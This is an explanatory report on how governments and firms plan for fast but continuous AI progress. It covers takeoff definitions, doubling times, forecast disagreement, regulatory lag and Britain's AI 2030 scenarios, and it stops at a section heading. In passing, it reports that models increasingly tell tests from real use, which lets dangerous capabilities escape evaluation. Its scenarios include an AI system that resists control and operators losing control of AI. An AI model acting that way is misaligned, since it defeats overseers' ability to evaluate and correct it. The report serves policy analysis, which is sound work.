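# How governments and firms plan for fast, disruptive AI progress without a discontinuity

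## What fast progress without a discontinuity means

Governments and companies are preparing for artificial intelligence (AI) that disrupts work, security and public services within a few years but improves along a trend rather than in one explosive jump. Ordinary lawmaking and budgets could keep up with slow progress, while most plans would come too late for a single breakthrough that changed everything within days. Fast progress along a trend leaves time to act, but nobody knows how much, and a law, a retraining programme or a data centre takes years to put in place.

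Writers on AI progress often use the word "takeoff", which AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies progress, describes as AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People describe takeoffs as slow or fast, but these labels are misleading because they conflate how fast progress is with how smooth it is.

### Smoothness and speed

A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the previous trend predicted. Progress is continuous if extending the previous trend would have roughly predicted it, however steep the trend is. This differs from the mathematical sense, in which even a very abrupt takeoff can be continuous, as Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out.

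The usual measure of pace is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. If it doubles every twelve months, it grows eightfold in three years. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 512-fold in three. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with no jumps, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would face far more change in that time under the faster one.

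Building heights show the opposite combination, a discontinuity in a field that progressed very slowly. The first great pyramids were much taller than anything built before them, and nobody built higher than the tallest of them for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, accordingly lists speed and continuity as separate factors.

### Attempts at an exact definition

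The best-known test comes from *Takeoff speeds*, in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, with a similar condition for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A takeoff is fast if the economy goes from familiar growth to doubling within a year, with no four-year doubling in between. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

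The test measures economic output, which can change suddenly even when the technology improves gradually. The forum essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts very small, it can grow steadily for years without noticeably changing total output, and then come to dominate it.

A reply in the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works out when steady AI growth would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Suppose human labour produces 100 units, AI output adds to that, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 and the total about 101. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in the human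 part would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 12.5 to 125. Over the preceding four years the total rose by only about an eighth, so the takeoff counts as fast, although AI output never left its trend. Christiano's test therefore detects steep economic growth, whether it comes from a jump or a steady trend.

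AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above its extrapolated past trend. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost all cognitive work as well as a human professional.) The size of the jump is the number of years it would have taken to make the same gain at the earlier rate. In computer chess, for example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. It excludes cases where a quantity rises from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as an infinite jump. Deciding how to extend the past trend still takes judgment.

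AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a moderate discontinuity as 10 to 100 years of progress arriving at once, and a large one as at least 100 years. The chess jump falls short of both. The steeper the trend, the larger the jump needed to meet these thresholds. Ten years of progress is a factor of about 1,000 on a trend that doubles yearly, and about a billion on one that doubles every four months. A model that arrived a full year ahead of that second trend would be eight times better than expected but still far below the ten-year threshold. For a planner, it is more useful to compare the size of the jump with the time an institution needs to respond, because a year's progress arriving at once is a serious matter for an agency that rewrites its rules every two years.

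A third approach is to estimate an interval instead of using labels. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He counts a task as readily automatable if organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised doing so. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI copies that would replace the people. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary.

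He measures the distance between the two points in "effective compute", the computing power that goes into training a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess is that the distance is a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. Crossing it takes about eight years in a simple calculation where AI gives no help to research, and about twelve in a more careful model, still without that help. Once partly capable AI speeds up research and raises output, the figure falls to about five years. A simulation over many possible values of the inputs has a median of about three years, with a tenth of cases taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

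Davidson sets no cut-off below which his interval counts as a discontinuity. His model assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort, so it generates steep paths but no true jumps. The closest it comes to a jump is when the distance between the two points is so small that a modest increase in training would cross it. He adjusts his personal estimates by eye for what the model leaves out, and still arrives at a median of three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, misdescribes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. That is close to the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Davidson expressly says is not his focus.

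According to AI Impacts, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. A transformation over five years is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale and may well be slow by Christiano's test, so a date range is more informative than either label.

### Why expect a smooth path, or a jump

Christiano's main argument is that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI, because the worse version is easier to make. That weaker system would already transform the world, with almost as much growth and military capability, so AGI would arrive in a world already in upheaval. AI Impacts adds historical evidence. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the group collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed discontinuously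 and developed 21 of them into case studies. Jumps of more than about ten years' progress were rare on measures that people care about.

Those who expect a jump reply that intelligence may be unlike other technologies. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, though little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement near the human level may bring an enormous return. AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, and that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to the individual brain. If developers aim at useful ability from the start, they should pass through the intermediate stages. Another argument for a jump is that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, which someone will find in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have found many simple things before,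 and discontinuities have still been rare.

The dispute depends on whether AI that falls just short of general ability is already very useful. If it is, money and effort will produce the intermediate systems, but not if weaker systems are nearly worthless because they lack some ingredient. The commercial success of chatbots well short of AGI favours the first view, though it doesn't show that the remaining steps will be small. The historical argument also has limits, since AI Impacts did this work mostly between 2015 and 2019, before today's systems, and regards the question as open.

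People who expect gradual AI progress may also consider it dangerous. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who has long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Capability, diffusion and effect

AI capability, its diffusion and its effect on society can move at different speeds. Capability is what the best existing system can do, though that system may be available only inside the company that built it. Diffusion is the spread of that capability into everyday use by firms, agencies and people. The effect on society is the resulting change in employment, productivity, security or politics. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the onset of societal transformation.

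New technologies can take a long time to affect the economy. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster because firms can distribute it immediately over the internet. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the number of users is weak evidence of how deeply firms have rebuilt their work around a tool. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past delays will hold for AI, partly because very capable systems might help to deploy themselves.

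This separation resolves some apparent disagreements about pace. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. It also explains why Davidson declined to define takeoff by growth in gross domestic product (GDP), because bottlenecks could delay the economic effect until long after a rapid rise in capability. Different duties also require tracking different quantities. A dangerous cyberattack capability matters as soon as one system has it, whereas employment policy can follow effects in the labour market.

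### How smooth improvement produces an abrupt effect

If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, a system that succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, completes the job with probability p^100. At 90% per step, it finishes the job about 0.003% of the time. At 99% it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A system can therefore improve only modestly on tests of single steps while going from useless to dependable for people who need the whole job done.

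Suppose now that the error rate per step halves every year, which is as regular a trend as one could ask for.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on the 100-step job | Longest job done half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | about 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | about 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% | about 111 steps |
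| 5 | 0.31% | 73% | about 222 steps |

A firm that tried the system in the first year would have had good reason to dismiss it, but three years later the system would finish more than half the jobs. If the firm buys only above some level of reliability, its demand will jump from nothing to a great deal when the system reaches that level, and firms with similar needs will start buying at about the same time.

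The last column illustrates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Here the length in steps doubles whenever the error rate halves. Real work doesn't follow this formula exactly. A system may detect and fix a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than the formula suggests, or one early misunderstanding may spoil every later step, so that the errors are not independent.

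The choice of measure can therefore create or remove an apparent jump. Sarma and colleagues cite research on "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models. When researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a finer measure, the probability that the model gave to its answers, they saw smooth improvement instead of sharp transitions. This is good evidence that the underlying progress was steady. Businesses that depend on complete answers may still see a sudden jump, because the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to them.

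### The boundary with an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. AI Impacts observes that this would "not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if the growth rate rose far enough and fast enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference.

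Doubling times help distinguish fast progress from an explosion. Under steady exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. If it falls once, from eight months to four, and then holds, the trend is steeper but still exponential. In an explosion, the doubling time keeps falling because better systems speed up the work on their successors. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The durations add up to 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months, by which time the formula predicts infinitely many doublings. No physical process can do that, so some limit must break the pattern first, and the dispute is over how much happens before then. A curve can also outgrow an exponential without its doubling time falling. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) reserves its term for growth whose rate itself accelerates, and excludes curves such as t·e^(kt), which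 pull away from e^(kt) while their own growth rate declines.

Continuous progress can lead to an intelligence explosion. Davidson's model already contains part of the loop, since AI shortens the interval by helping with research. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a warning about an explosion that would compress years of AI progress into months or less, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they considered the explosion uncertain but worth preparing for, and that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era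 of human history is here* (2026) had reported that pieces of the loop were falling into place, though humans still chose the research goals and checked the results.

### Hard cases

Fast progress may become faster without a discontinuity. Suppose the doubling time falls from eight months to four and stays there. After one year the technology has made two years of progress at the old rate, and after three years it has made six, so a plan based on the old trend is badly wrong. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity, because the progress did not arrive on one occasion. It would become an explosion only if the doubling time kept shrinking because of AI's own contribution to research. In the first months, an observer cannot tell whether the doubling time will settle at a new level or keep shrinking in this way.

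A company may also improve a system steadily in private for a year and then release it, so that the capability available to the public jumps. A government that watches only product launches would record a discontinuity, while one that can see the company's internal results would not. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs the case for OpenAI's strategy without fully endorsing it, concludes that holding systems back can make deployed capability less continuous. It adds that a ban on large training runs could let unused computing power accumulate, allowing a sudden advance once the ban ends. This argument counts against delay only to the extent that the build-up happens, and it leaves out what regulators and safety researchers might do with the time.

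Prices can fall suddenly as well. Imagine a system that handles an insurance claim as well as a clerk but costs twice as much to run, so hardly anyone uses it. If the cost drops by nine tenths in one month, adoption may surge even though capability has not changed. A chart of cost per claim may then show a large discontinuity that a chart of capability would not. Davidson's measure would register the change, because "readily automate" requires that automation be profitable and that enough copies can run. Christiano's would register it only if the savings were large enough to change world output.

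## Why uncertainty about pace makes planning hard

By the time a parliament has passed a law on AI and an agency has hired staff to enforce it, the systems the drafters had in mind are out of date. How far out of date depends on the pace of progress, which nobody can state with confidence. Most governments lack both good forecasts, which would make long delays matter less, and the ability to react quickly, which would make poor forecasts matter less.

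### What a two-year delay means

If a law takes two years from first draft to taking effect, how much AI improves in that time depends on the doubling time. The best-documented measure is the time horizon, which researchers estimate mainly on software tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts its doubling time at roughly seven months over the past six years. Estimates based on recent models are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated about four months in May 2026. METR, the research organisation behind the measurements, gave 89 days for the period since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). It later revised some recent time horizons down, so 89 days is at the fast end of the range.

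Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems could complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes. Starting from there, two years of steady growth would have these results:

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | A 30-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 11-fold | about 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 32 hours, or four working days |
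| 89 days | about 290-fold | about 145 hours, or just over three and a half working weeks |

A longer delay also increases the effect of an error about the pace. A planner who assumed a doubling time of seven months when the true figure was four would be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 after six months, 6 after two years, and more than 14 after three years. An agency that can change its rules every six months therefore needs a much less accurate forecast than one that depends on new legislation.

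Even publications that only describe AI become outdated quickly. The report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, gave 30 minutes as the length of task that AI could complete at a given success rate. By 8 May 2026, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about six times as long. METR had changed its test tasks in between, so progress may not account for the whole difference. Sarma and colleagues note that the report's previous edition, from January 2025, needed two updates that year because an annual cycle was too slow.

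Rules that depend on a fixed number become outdated in a similar way. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, though the rate could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Two years after the threshold was set, a developer could reach the same capability with a quarter of that computation at the lowest rate, a ninth at the central rate, or a thirty-sixth at the highest.

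These calculations describe capability, not its effect on output or employment. A success rate of 80% is too low for many professional uses, and the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and staff training, according to Bengio and colleagues. A law that takes two years to pass might therefore arrive in time for medical AI but too late for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which need no approval.

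### Pacing, control and evidence

Writers on technology policy name three difficulties of this kind and sometimes treat them as one. The pacing problem is the oldest complaint about lag. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

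Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) adds that gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts may be slowing the law down while technology accelerates. As a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others under no effective rules at all. The EU's AI Act illustrates both risks, since it took over three years to pass and leaves out defence and labour-market disruption, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out.

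In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends "soft law", meaning standards, codes and other commitments that no court enforces directly. He argues that soft law is flawed but better than the alternatives. It can change faster than a statute, but a company under commercial pressure can also abandon it quickly.

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology early on, when it does not yet know the effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms, workers and infrastructure depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, can arise with a technology that develops slowly, as the car did.

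The capabilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence is also becoming harder to get because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

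A public employment service that uses AI to decide which jobseekers get extra help could run into all of these difficulties:

- **Pacing problem:** Parliament knows exactly which rule it wants, but by the time the rule applies, the service has moved to a different kind of system.
- **Collingridge dilemma:** During a pilot in two offices, the service could easily drop the system but cannot tell what it will do to people's careers. Ten years later the effects are plain, but the caseworkers who could do the job without it have left.
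- **Evidence dilemma:** A regulator must decide on a national roll-out before a three-year study of the pilot is complete, and expects the study to describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. If parliament acted faster, that would ease the pacing problem, but the regulator would still need quicker studies. Neither change would bring back the caseworkers. The service would have had to keep some of them on from the start, at a cost that would look wasteful if the system turned out well.

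Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) objects that such discussions have an air of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances whatever society and governments do. The objection has some merit for AI, because progress depends on very large investments that companies can cut and governments can influence. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of today's largest training runs at about $500 million each and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies may stop investing if revenue disappoints. The pace is therefore partly a matter of choice, but no single government or firm makes that choice, and planners in most countries have to take the pace as given.

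Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that governments need not respond to every risk in the same way. There is enough evidence of some harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, to justify safeguards now. For harms that are still uncertain, public bodies can state in advance what would lead them to tighten controls. This makes the evidence dilemma easier to manage, but officials must still judge when the evidence is good enough, and Xavier has not tested the framework in practice.

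### How far the forecasts diverge

Better forecasts would help with all of these problems, but informed people disagree by decades. Most of the forecasts concern the arrival of AGI, which is an imperfect guide to the pace of progress before then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. Sarma and colleagues report the other figures in the table, which come from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions; and the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers.

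| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2025 | AGI | about 2030 |
| Metaculus | early 2026 | AGI by the website's own criteria | about 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI by a strict definition | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI by a strict definition | 2050 |
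| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Some leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, expect AGI within one to four years. The AI Impacts survey predates today's systems, so its dates are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of current opinion. It asked the same profession one question about tasks and another about labour, and the median answers were 69 years apart, whereas the forecasts of Kokotajlo and the expert panel differ by only 20 years.

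Different definitions also explain part of that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's criteria are less demanding, so a system could easily meet them years before it met the institute's.

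The panel's dates, including 2050, are also conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, but these figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions.

Experts disagree even when they all answer the same question. Their forecasts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts and found that each accounted for about half of the variation across all its questions. A government that knew which experts to trust would still face about half of the uncertainty.

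Planners need to know how fast AI will advance as well as when new capabilities will arrive, and opinion is divided on both. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

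Even short-range forecasts can look too low almost immediately. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of the software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

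The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for AI reaching eight hours, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the general public 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from METR's May result. AI would get there before the end of 2026 if the doubling time is four months, and by early 2027 if it is seven months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a planner who adopts their median should know that it amounts to a prediction that the trend will break soon.

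No group of forecasters has a track record good enough to settle the question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts did no better than non-experts. The predictions also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made, though the data were limited. The expert panel's estimate of 2050, which is 24 years away, falls within that range.

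Sarma and colleagues treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a real signal because it appears across several independent methods. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The shift is therefore good evidence that informed people have changed their minds, but weaker evidence that their new dates are right.

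Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are, or even on what those outcomes are. The pace of AI progress is deeply uncertain in this sense. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published scenarios for 2030 that range from a standstill to rapid acceleration. Xavier notes that the OECD attaches no probabilities to these scenarios and finds too little evidence to rule any of them out.

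### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can affect what they predict. Predictions of fast progress attract money and talented people, which may speed progress up. They may also bring regulation, which may slow it down. Predictions of slow progress can reduce investment or make governments complacent.

Moore's Law is the standard example of a forecast that helped an industry plan. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry then based its technology roadmaps on that observation, so that chip designers, equipment makers and investors all prepared for the same pace. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because each company expected its competitors to overtake it if it fell behind. The forecast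 was useful partly because it coordinated many separate plans.

The people who forecast AI progress often have a stake in what others believe. Sarma and colleagues warn that well-funded participants could move a prediction market with few traders. A successful warning can also look like a mistake afterwards. If a forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks leads hospitals and power companies to strengthen their defences, and few attacks succeed, critics may conclude that the spending was unnecessary. A ministry should record in advance what it expects to happen without its measures, or it will learn little from the outcome.

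### The argument for planning on fast progress

If nobody can say how fast AI will advance, governments might plan for the case in which a mistake would cost most. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument, which rests on three premises:

1. Preparing early costs little if progress turns out to be slow.
2. Preparing late costs a great deal if progress turns out to be fast.
3. The preparations are useful either way.

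If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s while governments were unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems might fail where lives depend on them, and countries without a coherent strategy might fall behind. If it arrived only in 2050, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s would have spent money early on technical staff, testing facilities and monitoring, all of which it could use anyway.

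Critics of planning for speculative scenarios point out that money spent on it is not available for present problems or beneficial uses of AI. Premature regulation can impose compliance costs that large companies bear more easily than start-ups. It can also concentrate power in a few companies by hindering open-source development, and it can restrict defensive uses of AI. It may discourage research too, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Because these harms are spread across many people and arrive late, decision-makers easily give them too little weight compared with a vivid catastrophe. Finally, anyone can defend one more safety measure by pointing to a small chance of disaster, an argument that can justify almost any amount of spending.

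Sarma and colleagues' report is a synthesis of existing work, most of which language models drafted and the human authors checked. It lays out the arguments without estimating the costs. A simple inequality shows what such an estimate would need. Let p be the probability of fast progress, L the loss it would cause an unprepared country, and e the share of that loss which a preparation would avert. Let C be the cost of the preparation and V the benefit it brings whatever the pace. The preparation is worthwhile if

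p > (C − V) / (e × L)

Suppose a preparation costs 1 unit and would avert a tenth of a 100-unit loss from fast progress. If it has no other benefit, it is worthwhile when the chance of fast progress exceeds 10%. If it also brings 0.8 units of everyday benefit, that threshold falls to 2%. If it would avert only a hundredth of the loss and has no other benefit, it would only break even if fast progress were certain.

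So e matters as much as the size of the disaster, though none of the three premises includes it. e also depends on the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time. A five-year training programme for government evaluators averts no harm if the danger comes in two years. The relevant probability is that progress will be fast enough to cause serious harm but slow enough for the preparation to be finished. This is a reason to start early with measures that work quickly, and it weakens the case for slow ones.

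The claim that preparing late is harmful seems the soundest of the three, because some mistakes are permanent. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can more easily remove the safeguards on such a model. A gradual path gives governments more chances to correct course than a sudden jump would, but only if they have people who can recognise what is happening.

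Some preparations, such as a team that can test AI systems, are useful at any pace of AI progress. Others, such as emergency income support for millions of displaced office workers, have little use if the disruption they are meant for never comes. The administrative work of making such payments possible may still help in another crisis.

The weakest premise is that early preparation costs little. Its supporters cite testing facilities and expert staff, which are cheap by the standards of national budgets, but then apply the premise to much larger measures. Licensing requirements, restrictions on open models and large new benefit schemes may all be justified, but they are expensive and hard to reverse. The Centre for Future Generations, which urges governments to act before the chance to shape AI has passed, warns that the EU's early rules may commit its institutions to a path that does not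 match how AI develops. The Collingridge dilemma applies to rules as well as to technology, because officials and companies build their routines around both.

The objection that preparing for fast AI progress would justify unlimited spending holds only if supporters set no limit on the possible loss. If they give a finite estimate, each further measure must prevent some additional harm, and a second testing laboratory will usually prevent less than the first. Unlimited stakes would support the opposite policy equally well, since someone could claim that millions will die if delay postpones medical discoveries, and therefore demand the removal of every safeguard.

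The argument therefore holds for particular measures but not as a general rule for policy. It strongly supports modest spending on people and tests that governments can use within a year or two. For costly or permanent measures, governments still need to estimate what each would cost and how much harm it would prevent, and they need a way to choose among them when the probabilities are disputed.

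## How governments build and use AI scenarios

A government that cannot settle on a forecast can still check how its plans would hold up in several possible futures. A scenario is a coherent account of one such future, written to test plans rather than to predict.

Britain's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote a detailed set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. It wants every department to use them as a common starting point, so that the health and finance ministries do not plan for incompatible futures.

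### From uncertainties to stories

The method dates from an earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). Officials prepared it quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. They consulted more than 70 experts and began with "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important but hard to predict. They chose five: how capable AI is, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each, they defined two plausible extremes for 2030, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations.

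Some combinations of outcomes contradict themselves, so officials compared every outcome with every other and discarded the implausible combinations, leaving thirteen. This technique is called morphological analysis. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and officials wrote a narrative for each. Because the experts voted for variety, the number of scenarios of a given kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is.

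The choice of uncertainties limits which scenarios can be described. The first edition treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI, which made it difficult to describe a world with widespread AI and few job losses. The 2026 edition makes labour displacement a sixth uncertainty and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. This allows 15,625 combinations, far too many to compare one by one, so officials kept the earlier framework and rewrote the scenarios within it.

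The scores cover only the plausible range for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. A high security score means that AI systems behave as intended and that misuse is less severe.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Security | Britain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | AI does routine digital work but adds little to growth |
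| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Cheap AI spreads, exposed sectors cut jobs and cyberattacks are frequent |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | The economy booms and unemployment stays stable |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels and profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Growth is rapid, unemployment is higher still and the leading AI system resists control |

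### Fast progress in the British set

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios describe fast progress without an intelligence explosion. In both, AI keeps improving at about its recent rate until it matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced human a month or longer. AI also does much of the research on new AI systems, but shortages of computing power and good data bring diminishing returns. In the Take-Off scenario, automated research sets off an intelligence explosion.

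Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different effects on work, so a government could not tell from even a perfect forecast of AI capability which one to prepare for. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Falling wages reduce consumer spending and cancel almost all the growth that AI would otherwise bring. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit therefore leaves the country.

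Open Frontier is a scenario in which slow progress is disruptive too. After 2028 an international conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and AI improves more slowly. But by then open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are almost as good as the best commercial ones. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems altogether. More workers are displaced than in Augmented Growth and security is much worse, although the AI is less capable.

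A comparison with the 2023 set shows how officials' view of the plausible range has changed:

- **Slow Burn** replaces AI Disappoints. Its adoption score falls from 2 to 1. Its access score rises from 1 to 2 in the office's comparison, although the narrative gives it 3.
- **Open Frontier** replaces AI Wild West, and its capability score falls from 3 to 1. Because scores are relative to the systems of the day, the lower score need not mean weaker AI. Officials changed it to show that this is now a world of slowing progress.
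- **Transformation Economy** replaces AI Disrupts the Workforce. Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because job losses on that scale require many more firms to use AI.
- **Take-Off** merges AI on a Knife Edge with Unpredictable Advanced AI. Its safety score is 1, whereas AI on a Knife Edge had 4.
- **Augmented Growth** is new.

The addition of Augmented Growth reverses a choice made in 2023, when officials left out any largely favourable scenario because most experts thought the benefits would not arrive without new policies. The 2026 set is more balanced, but it also presents ministers with an attractive future that comes about without any new British policy.

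### What other sets vary and hold fixed

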